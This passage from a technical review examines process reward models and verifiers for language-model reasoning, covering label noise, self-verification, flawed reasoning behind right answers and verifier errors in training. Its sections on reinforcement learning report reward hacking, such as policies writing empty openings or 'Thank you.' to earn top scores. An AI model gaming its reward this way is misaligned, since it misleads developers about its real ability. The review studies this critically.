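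With hard labels, a single success in eight rollouts marks a step as correct. If the policy recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance of mislabelling that step as correct is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 rollouts it is 97%. More rollouts do help to label correct steps on hard problems. If the policy reaches the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, eight rollouts all fail in 43% of cases, but 32 all fail in only 3%. Increasing the number of rollouts therefore means fewer correct steps are marked wrong, but more wrong steps are marked correct. A stronger policy can have the same effect, since it fails less often after correct steps but also recovers from more wrong ones.

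*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels with human ones on PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people have marked. The hard labels, produced using rollouts from seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, agreed with the human ones only 61–67% of the time. Agreement was highest for a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters and was 63% for a general model with 32 billion. Discounting rollouts that had corrected the step being tested raised agreement to 67–71%.

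Requiring more successes doesn't seem to help. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tried thresholds up to seven successes in eight, and their PRM got worse as the threshold rose.

A different approach is to let the verifier represent repairs directly. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate two probabilities at each step: α, the chance that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and β, the chance that it repairs reasoning that had gone wrong. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new probability is

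p · (1 − α) + (1 − p) · β

Suppose a bakery solution begins "4 × 6 = 26", for which α = 0.9. The score p falls from 1 to 0.1. The next step is "no, 4 × 6 = 24", with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, and the score rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. The false step keeps its low score while the corrected solution gets a high one. Conditional reward modelling, described earlier, can't raise the score after a correction because it treats the first error as final.

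The formula also lets developers train on final answers without assuming that every step of a successful solution was valid. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K's human labels and many solutions labelled only by outcome. They report average gains over Qwen's PRM of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

### Labels from rollouts, a model and people

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on step labels from three sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and then used it to choose among eight solutions. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and accuracy at accepting error-free ones, so a PRM can't score well by accepting or rejecting everything.

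| Source of the labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and accepted 54% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 30% and accepted 86%. Some of this difference may arise because the human labels covered a different set of solutions. The other two sets of labels covered the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is clearer evidence against rollout labels.

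The order is reversed in the last column. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM gets credit for accepting a right answer with flawed reasoning and may lose credit for rejecting one. That is plausible, but the three PRMs scored within a point of each other, so the reversal could be chance. All three also did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes between verifiers that differ greatly in how well they find errors.

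ProcessBench also includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. On these, Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained on rollout labels, found the error 14% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the PRM trained on human labels. Only two PRMs exceeded 50%, both of which the team built with a later method. In four of the other PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these PRMs worked largely as outcome verifiers. This may be one reason PRM scores track correctness best near the end of a solution.

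Human labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two PRMs, one trained on PRM800K, on solutions sorted by whether the reasoning and the answer were correct. The scores followed the answer much more closely than the reasoning. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning scored about as well as sound ones, and solutions with good reasoning but a wrong answer scored nearly as badly as those where both were wrong.

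The Qwen team's later method keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and the model judge agree on where the first error is. In a trial, this kept about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM matched one trained on all the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter PRM the team released scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting by 1.4 points in best-of-8. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when asked to find the error.

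### What a step-level reward model responds to

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, removed parts of a reward model's input to see which parts it needed. They split each step into a plan in words and an equation that carries it out. One copy of Llama-3-8B wrote the plans and another wrote the equations.

The team ran 500 iterations of MCTS on each training problem, scored the rollouts against the known answers, and kept pairs of steps whose values differed by more than 0.7. They then trained reward models on different parts of these solutions. At test time, each reward model picked the best of five candidates at every step. The table gives the results for reward models built on DeepSeekMath.

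| What the reward model saw | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.47 | 31.16 |
| All the words and equations so far | 86.20 | 38.58 |
| All the equations, without the words | 85.82 | 39.64 |
| The latest equation only | 82.11 | 37.46 |
| Everything so far and the next plan, without its equation | 79.38 | 30.98 |

Removing the words made no significant difference on either benchmark, and a second set of reward models, built on Qwen2-7B, gave the same result. Removing the earlier equations did lower accuracy, so the reward model's scores depended partly on whether a calculation followed from previous ones. But the latest equation alone accounted for about half of the gain on GSM8K and most of it on MATH.

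Reasoning in words may still be useful, because the policy wrote a plan before every equation and may have needed it to find the right one. Once the equation is written, the words may add little. For example, "4 + 6 = 10" reveals the mistaken plan without any explanation.

The last row is more worrying for searches that score plans, because the reward model was almost no help when given only the next plan in words. Ma and colleagues conclude that these models struggle to judge logic expressed in natural language. The test is slightly unfair, because the labels depended on how well the second model carried out the plan, which the reward model couldn't see. The version built on Qwen2-7B also gained 3.26 points on GSM8K from plans alone, although it gained almost nothing on MATH. Still, a legal argument or a proof in prose has few equations, so a verifier that relies mostly on equations may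 be of little use there.

### A model's judgement of its own work

Xie and colleagues tested how well their policy's self-evaluations separated correct solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Self-evaluation (AUC, %) | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 62.0 | 48.1 | 55.8 |
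| With a reference answer | 74.7 | 76.6 | 65.2 |

Without a reference answer, the model's judgement on MATH was no better than chance. Even with one in the prompt, it ranked the wrong solution higher about a quarter of the time. Worked solutions also raised the accuracy of the search's labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. The search already had an answer key when it reached 81.2%, so that figure doesn't show what the model could do alone.

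*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang et al., 2023) found that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback could make their answers worse. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan et al., 2024) found that repeated revision could raise a model's own score for its text without raising human ratings.

More recent models are much better judges, at least of other models' work. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models, which people with experience of olympiad mathematics marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-5, which had written none of the proofs, agreed with the human verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). Using a model to choose among several proofs of the same statement raised the share of correct ones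 from 26% to 36%, and a method based on ranking the proofs raised it to 47%.

However, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) points out that in the same data, models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models similarly tended to accept wrong solutions that they or a model from the same family had written. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier from another family.

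A verifier with higher overall accuracy can be less useful if it accepts more wrong solutions. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time on every problem and keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. One verifier accepts every right solution and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are 94% accurate, and 93.75% of the solutions it accepts are right (0.90 out of 0.96). Another accepts 90% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, but nearly 99% of the solutions it accepts are right (0.81 out of 0.82). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* therefore recommends predicting a verifier's benefit from the policy's accuracy and the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are right.

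A model might accept its own errors because it prefers its own style or because it makes the same mistake twice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tries to separate these explanations using questions about medical images. Verifiers sometimes favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers more strongly. A general preference for their own style can't fully explain that difference, but repeated mistakes could, since a model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when checking its answer.

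Whether a model wrote the answer it is judging sometimes makes little difference. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models judged their own answers much as they did when acting as outside judges who could see the reasoning. Both sets of judgements differed significantly from those made with the reasoning hidden. Apparently, a long chain of reasoning can mislead a judge whether or not the judge wrote it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference in four models that revised texts to meet checkable instructions, and notes that earlier studies found the bias most clearly when models scored open-ended writing.

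One of those earlier studies, from 2024, found that models favoured their own text, and that those better at recognising it tended to favour it more. Another, by Xu and colleagues (2024), found that self-refinement amplified this bias in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. This is a problem for self-reflection on questions without an answer key, where developers most need it.

Developers can train models to judge whether their own solutions are correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains three models only on this task. On six benchmarks, they then solved problems about as well as models trained to produce answers, and sometimes better, with much shorter reasoning. Judging and solving therefore seem to draw on some of the same abilities, and a model's untrained judgement may fall well short of what it could learn.

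### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking final answers against an answer key rejects wrong ones however persuasive the solution is, but it also passes right ones reached by bad reasoning. For example, a solution to the bakery problem could add the 6 rolls on a tray to the 9 sold and pass with the correct answer of 15, even though adding those numbers makes no sense.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on competition problems. They gave 146 problems with definite answers to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The models got 117 right. Mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning in those solutions and found it sound in only 58 (49.6%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right, but none of those solutions was sound.

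The standard was strict enough that one unjustified step failed a solution, and the faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples. Such a solution may be incomplete without containing anything false, and a contestant who only has to supply a number might reasonably work that way. The paper's text also gives 57.7% as the share of sampled solutions from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, that contain flaws, but its table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers on those problems that had sound reasoning.

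Automatic judges had difficulty detecting these flaws. Guo and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9%, and 83.4% when it checked each step separately. Flagging every solution to the 146 problems would score about 75%, nearly as high as the first figure.

How often models reach the right answer without a valid proof varies a lot between models. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models for full proofs on problems with numerical answers and allowed minor omissions. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

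How often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer also depends on the problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, and argues that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer when so many answers are possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the checking, so it may have missed some flaws. But the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the olympiad figures, because MATH-500 is much easier. In hand-checked solutions, Zhang and colleagues found that flawed reasoning behind right answers became more common as problems got harder. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, also from hand-checked solutions.

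A model judge that picks the better of two responses has only two options, so it can easily be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct choice with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. Training or selecting judges by their verdicts alone therefore has the same weakness as training a policy on final answers alone.

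Wang and colleagues checked solutions chosen by best-of-N, a weighted vote and two kinds of tree search, all using learned verifiers. As the search budget grew, accuracy generally rose whether measured by the answer key or by human checking, but the gap between the two measures remained. The gap was larger for coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time, but with 256 guesses per problem its coverage would be about 23%.

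## Do the verifier's errors pass into the trained model?

A scoring error at answer time spoils one answer, but in training it can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. Whether it does depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose a scorer reverses a fifth of its labels at random. The DPO loss is then lowest when β times the gap between the two steps is log 4, about 1.4, so the policy still learns to prefer the better step, though less strongly. Now suppose there are five equally common types of problem, and the scorer is always right on four and always wrong on the fifth. It still mislabels a fifth of the pairs, but the policy learns to prefer the worse step on the fifth type.

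The evidence that a verifier's errors pass into the trained model is strong for reinforcement learning in which a learned verifier supplies all of the reward, but indirect for training on preference pairs from search trees.

### Wrong labels in preference pairs

Checking the final answers in the tree against an answer key removes many of the worst labels. Xie and colleagues keep only pairs on paths to a right answer. In the bakery problem, the weak policy never reaches 15 from "4 + 6 = 10", so that step can't become the preferred one, however highly the model rates it.

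Checking against the answer key still accepts any solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. A false step can also score higher than a true one by luck. The weak policy finishes correctly half the time from "4 × 6 = 24" and three times in eight from the false "4 × 6 = 26". If a search tries each step twice and compares the success rates, the true step wins 41% of the time and the false one 22%, with ties making up the rest. So about 35% of the pairs with a winner teach the policy to prefer the false step. With 32 tries each, the share would still be about one in seven. Xie and colleagues ran only five iterations of search per step, so many of their candidates may have been visited only once or twice.

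Developers can discard pairs whose gap in value is below a threshold, as STAIR does. In this example, keeping only the pairs where one step succeeded twice and the other never did would cut the share of wrong labels from 35% to 26%, but would also discard 87% of the comparisons. Like Xie and colleagues' label smoothing, a threshold reduces the harm from chance errors but doesn't remove consistent ones, because a step that the scorer always overrates scores much higher than the other step in its pair.

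Xie and colleagues' runs with written solutions show roughly how much wrong labels harm the trained policy. The solutions removed almost nine tenths of the errors in the training signal, but the policy gained only one to three points on the two maths benchmarks. Some of that gain may have come from good steps in the solutions that the policy might not have found by itself, rather than from the cleaner labels.

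A direct test would be to build a known error into the scorer, train a policy on the resulting pairs, and count how often the policy makes that error on new problems. Xie and colleagues didn't run such a test. The more direct evidence comes from preference training without trees and from reinforcement learning.

### Gains and losses between rounds

During Xie and colleagues' training, accuracy on the ARC-Challenge validation questions repeatedly peaked and then dipped. Their explanation, described earlier, is that a mediocre solution that loses in one round can recover by beating a worse one in the next. Scoring errors that built up from round to round would look similar, but this explanation doesn't require any wrong labels.

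They recommend optimising for longer on each batch, so that the mediocre solution becomes too unlikely to appear in the next round. That is good advice if the labels are clean, but longer optimisation also fits any wrong labels more closely. The explanation is purely theoretical, and a scorer that got worse over the rounds could produce a similar curve. The team stopped training early, about halfway through the data in the commonsense runs, which limits the damage in either case.

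### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise even though it doesn't use a reward model during training. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven settings of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

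As the policy moved further from its reference copy, its win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on this movement, policies did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Larger models and models trained with IPO declined less. The IPO loss aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas the DPO loss always rewards a wider one. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

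This happens because the loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the data. Suppose that "4 × 6 = 24" is preferred to "6 × 4 = 24" in one pair, the reverse is preferred in another, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also makes them equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts the other 98% on "4 + 6 = 10", which is in neither pair. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved a lot of probability to sequences outside the data.

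So preference training can make a policy worse even when every label is right. This strengthens the case for building new trees each round, because once the policy starts writing "4 + 6 = 10", the next search can find that step and reject it. A different loss may also help a little. When Xie and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, the results were similar overall, but accuracy on the held-out science dataset rose from 88.5% to 89.8%.

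These summarisation results are dated. The models were weak and another model judged their output, so the point at which performance declined is a poor guide to when it would decline in maths training with an answer key. Later work turns the probability ratio in DPO into a step-level reward that developers can keep correcting, as described below.

### A verifier as the only reward

Reinforcement learning gives a policy many more chances to find a verifier's weaknesses, because each attempt earns a new score and the policy moves towards whatever scored well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, using a PRM's score as the only reward. They tracked accuracy against the answer key but didn't train on it.

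| PRM supplying the reward | Score for a whole solution | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Last step's score | about 0.1 → above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest step score | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The paper's abstract combines the two runs into one result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the policies failed in different ways. With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen PRM, it ended up writing a single sentence to announce that it would solve the problem step by step. That PRM was trained to find the first wrong step, and a solution with no mathematical claims has no wrong step to find. This is an extreme case of a step that is correct but not promising.

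Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording cut it to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed.

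In a separate test on existing solutions, rewording had made almost no difference. Changes in wording, length or order moved the average score by 0.04 at most. The verifiers were less consistent about broken logic:

| Change to the question or solution | Qwen PRM, average change in score | Skywork PRM, average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
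| Unsupported assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |

A good verifier would give a very low score in all three cases. Even where the Qwen PRM's average score fell sharply, many corrupted solutions kept high scores. According to the paper's text, the Skywork PRM was much better than the Qwen PRM at detecting an unrelated question, but the paper's averages suggest the opposite, so this comparison isn't reliable.

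A Skywork PRM was insensitive to style in ordinary solutions, yet style accounted for much of the reward after training. This may be partly because the first test used a version with 7 billion parameters and the training run used one with 1.5 billion. But over-optimisation would produce the same pattern, because a verifier can be insensitive to the variations in style that people test and still reward the unusual style that a policy finds by trial and error.

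The experiment shows that a policy can learn to raise its PRM scores without getting better at mathematics. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because AIME problems were far too hard for this policy, which left it few correct solutions to learn from, and the team reports no comparison run with the answer key as the reward. The work on more robust verifiers found that PRM rewards raised accuracy with stronger policies and easier problems.

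### Crediting a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the problem on how reinforcement learning adds up step scores. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, so a policy can make up for a bad step by adding good-looking ones. For example:

- A right solution with two steps scoring 0.9 and 0.8 has a sum of 1.7 and a lowest score of 0.8.
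- A wrong one that restates the question four times at 0.9 each, then writes "4 + 6 = 10" at 0.1, has a sum of 3.7 and a lowest score of 0.1.

Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, since the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero. PURE does this by multiplying each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), without changing the rest of the training code. With T = 0.1, a step scoring 0.1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring 0.9, so the sum of the weighted scores is close to the lowest score.

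The team trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80 its average accuracy over five benchmarks was about 30%, well below the 39.5% it had started with. The policy had learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it. Worst-step credit did much better:

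| Reward (average accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer key for every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM with worst-step credit, no answers | 45.6 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| The same, with answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

(For the maths model with 7 billion parameters, the paper gives the average without answers as 49.3%, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%.)

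Training with the PRM alone roughly matched training with the answer key, in about 30% as many steps. This is a good result for learned rewards, but it depended on stopping in time. At step 270 the true accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter maths model dropped sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The model had started to give empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The table gives the best checkpoint saved during training, which would be hard to identify without an answer key.

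Rewarding a model by its lowest step score therefore stops it from gaining reward by padding its answer, but not by evading the problem. Tiwari and colleagues also did this in their run with the Qwen PRM, and a single empty sentence received the maximum reward.

Adding some outcome checks helped more. With answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and all three policies did better than with the full answer key. The five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from one small contest set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks the lead is only about 0.6 points. The leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points with the other two policies are more convincing because they don't depend on one benchmark.

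Outcome checks also miss some bad solutions. In one run that used them, the team doubled the weight of the PRM's reward, and training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so they passed the outcome check, and the PRM's training data had contained no such text. The first of these solutions appeared only about five updates before the collapse.

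### Updating the reward from outcomes

A fixed verifier falls behind as the policy changes, and retraining it on new step labels is expensive. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 gave this cost as one reason for relying on outcome checks. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a cheaper way to keep the verifier up to date. Their method, PRIME, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a verifier trained only on whole solutions can also score their parts, if developers write its score as

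r(solution) = β · log( π_v(solution) / π_ref(solution) )

Here π_v is a language model used as the verifier, and π_ref is a frozen reference model. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum of one term per token. If π_v gives "24" a probability of 0.8 after "4 × 6 =" and π_ref gives it 0.4, the term for that token is β · log 2.

In PRIME, the verifier starts as a copy of the policy, so at first all its rewards are zero. At each step the policy writes four solutions per problem, which are checked against an answer key or a program's tests, and the results are used to update the verifier. The policy then trains on the verifier's token rewards and the outcome reward together.

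PRIME raised a fine-tuned model's average over seven maths and coding benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% after 240 steps. Training on outcomes alone raised it to 36.9%. Each PRIME step took about 28% longer because of the extra model, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. In an 800-step run, it kept a lead of 3.7%.

Cui and colleagues also measured how often verifiers scored a right solution above a wrong one as training went on. A fixed verifier, trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples from other models, started well but became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. Verifiers that the team kept updating became more accurate. This is good evidence that developers can't predict how reliable a verifier will be later in training from its accuracy beforehand.

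PRIME needs an outcome check for every problem, so it can't be used for tasks like writing a legal opinion or replying to a worried patient, where learned scores would be most useful. The accuracy test also used whole solutions, so a verifier could pass it and still reward bad steps that happen to lead to right answers.

### Retraining a verifier on its own results

If developers retrain a verifier on trees that it scored itself, its mistakes can grow. Suppose the verifier scores the wrong first step, "4 + 6 = 10", higher than the correct one, "4 × 6 = 24", and each round of training doubles the odds that the policy writes the higher-scored step. A weak policy that initially writes the wrong step 40% of the time will write it 84% of the time after three rounds. With correct labels, the figure would have fallen to 8%. The trees that train the next verifier therefore contain more of the wrong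 step, with high scores attached.

Checking the leaves against an answer key would break this particular loop, since the weak policy never reaches the right answer from 10. Methods without an answer key lack this correction. Zheng and colleagues' survey describes self-rewarding methods, in which one model both writes and evaluates its reasoning. STAIR's PRM runs a similar risk because it learned from the policy's own ratings.

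Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) ran the closest experiments on retraining, in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. They studied verifiers that check one requirement of a task, and asked whether a verifier's measured accuracy is still informative after the policy has improved. They didn't use search trees.

In one of their tests on GSM8K, a solution had to give the right answer and put it in a box, and the verifier checked only the box. DPO raised the share of solutions with a box from 42% to 98%. The verifier's AUC, measured against overall success, fell from 0.92 to 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. But the verifier was still almost perfect at spotting a missing box. The measurement had changed because

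AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

where q is the share of failed solutions that do have a box, A_own measures how well the verifier ranks successes above failures without a box, and A_cross does the same for failures with one. Before training, q was 0.16, and 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 is about 0.92. Afterwards q was 0.96, and 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 is about 0.51. Almost all the remaining failures were wrong answers in boxes, which this verifier was never meant to catch. Even an exact test for the box would have dropped to 0.52.

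A developer who saw the AUC fall might retrain the verifier on the policy's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this on a different task, where two language models, Llama and Phi, designed programs for processing heart recordings. The verifier classified designs by whether they were valid and met limits on time and memory. The table shows the verifier's AUC on the models' original outputs.

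| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, boosted trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New outputs, labelled by overall success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| New outputs, labelled by whether they met the limits | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus older outputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labelling by overall success damaged the verifier in every case. When the damaged verifier helped choose among 16 designs, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. Correct labels didn't always prevent the damage, because the improved policies seldom broke the limits and so gave the verifier few failures to learn from. Putting older outputs back into the training data solved the problem.

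These verifiers were small and the retraining results come from a single benchmark, so the results show how the damage can happen but not how common it is among PRMs. They also seem to conflict with PRIME, where updating the verifier on new outputs and outcome labels made it more accurate. This is probably because PRIME's verifier is meant to predict the overall outcome, which is what the labels measure. A PRM that judges whether each step is valid has a narrower task, which outcome labels fit less well.

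Cui and colleagues also measured accuracy on solutions from the current policy. A verifier could do well on that test even if it had forgotten how to detect mistakes the policy no longer makes, and then miss those mistakes if they returned with a later policy or a longer search. Developers who retrain a verifier on new trees can guard against this fairly easily by keeping old mistakes in the training data and testing the verifier on them separately.

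## Do the gains hold on unfamiliar problems?

Tree search can fail on unfamiliar problems for two reasons. The verifier may misjudge steps unlike those in its training data and so guide the search poorly. Or the policy may have learned habits from search traces that work on the training problems but on few others. The evidence on verifiers is fairly extensive but mixed. There is much less evidence on policies trained with search trees, and most of what researchers know about transfer comes from training without trees.

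Problems can be unfamiliar to different degrees. A harder level of the same test is a small change, a new test in the same subject is a bigger one, and a new subject or kind of task is bigger still. This scale is rough. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training examples that share the test problems' topic with examples that share their solution method. Sharing a method gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one experiment and 14.3 in another, even though the same-topic examples looked more like the test problems. So an algebra problem that calls for working backwards may be better preparation for a geometry problem that does too than another geometry problem would be.

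### A harder level of the same test

Yu and colleagues, whose beam search fell behind plain sampling as the budget grew, also tested it on MATH difficulty levels left out of training. They trained on levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 and tested on level 4, then trained on levels 1 to 4 and tested on level 5. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points.

| Scorer and test level | One solution, level in training | One solution, level left out | 32 solutions, level in training | 32 solutions, level left out |
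|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, level 4 | +17.7 | +14.1 | −19.3 | −25.8 |
| Value model, level 5 | +7.0 | +1.2 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, level 4 | +13.5 | +8.1 | −43.8 | −46.1 |
| PRM, level 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search guided by the value model clearly did worse on the missing levels. On level 5, its lead with one solution almost disappeared, and its deficit with 32 solutions grew by nearly nine points. The PRM's deficits grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, or two to three problems out of about 130 at each level. That probably doesn't mean the PRM was more robust, because it trailed by almost 44 points on level 4 even after training on that level and so had less room to get worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in its training data had already weakened it.

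The verifier may not be the only cause, because the team also retrained the policy on the reduced data. A policy that was not trained on level 5 problems probably produces fewer viable prefixes, and a search is most likely to discard viable prefixes when they are rare. Leaving out a level also makes the training set smaller. A cleaner test would keep the policy fixed and compare two verifiers, one trained without level 5 problems and the other without the same number of randomly chosen problems.

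The results for near-random selection, one of the remedies the team tried, also suggest that the value model's scores were less reliable on the missing levels. Near-random selection beat taking the model's top choices by 11.2 points on each of those levels, compared with 6.1 on MATH as a whole. However, the MATH figure includes easy problems, so difficulty could also explain the difference.

### New tests in mathematics

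Qwen trained its PRM on GSM8K and MATH problems. Cinquin and colleagues found that the PRM's score for the last step correlated with correctness at 0.56 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH, but at an average of 0.47 on their other 21 problem sets. They conclude that the PRM generalises poorly, though the results varied a lot between sets. On six of the 21, including the difficult OlympiadBench, the correlation was higher than on GSM8K.

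A low correlation doesn't always make a verifier less useful. The correlation was lowest on the CARP_EN set, at 0.14, but best-of-8 still solved 61.7% of the problems. At least one of the eight samples was right on only 63.1%, so the PRM rarely missed a right answer when there was one. The correlation was probably low because the PRM gave high scores to wrong solutions on problems the policy never solved.

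The accuracy figures show little sign that the PRM was less useful on unfamiliar test sets. On the 21 unfamiliar sets, best-of-8 beat a majority vote by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 points on GSM8K and MATH. Two very small sets inflate the 1.4-point gain, but it is still 0.7 points without them. Beam search trailed best-of-8 by about 0.9 points on the unfamiliar sets and 0.6 on the familiar ones. Even the collapse of MCTS on multiple-choice science questions can't be due to the PRM alone, because beam search with the same PRM scored 73.5% on them.

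*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* gives stronger evidence that a verifier can transfer. Its verifier was trained on GSM8K and MATH, then guided a search on AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, and ASDiv, a set of school word problems. With about 23,000 tokens per problem, the search solved 24 of the AMC23 problems (60%) and a majority vote solved 12 (30%). The paper calls this an improvement of up to 30%, meaning percentage points. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but with only 40 problems its exact size is very uncertain. On ASDiv's 301 problems, the search solved 295 and the vote solved 286.

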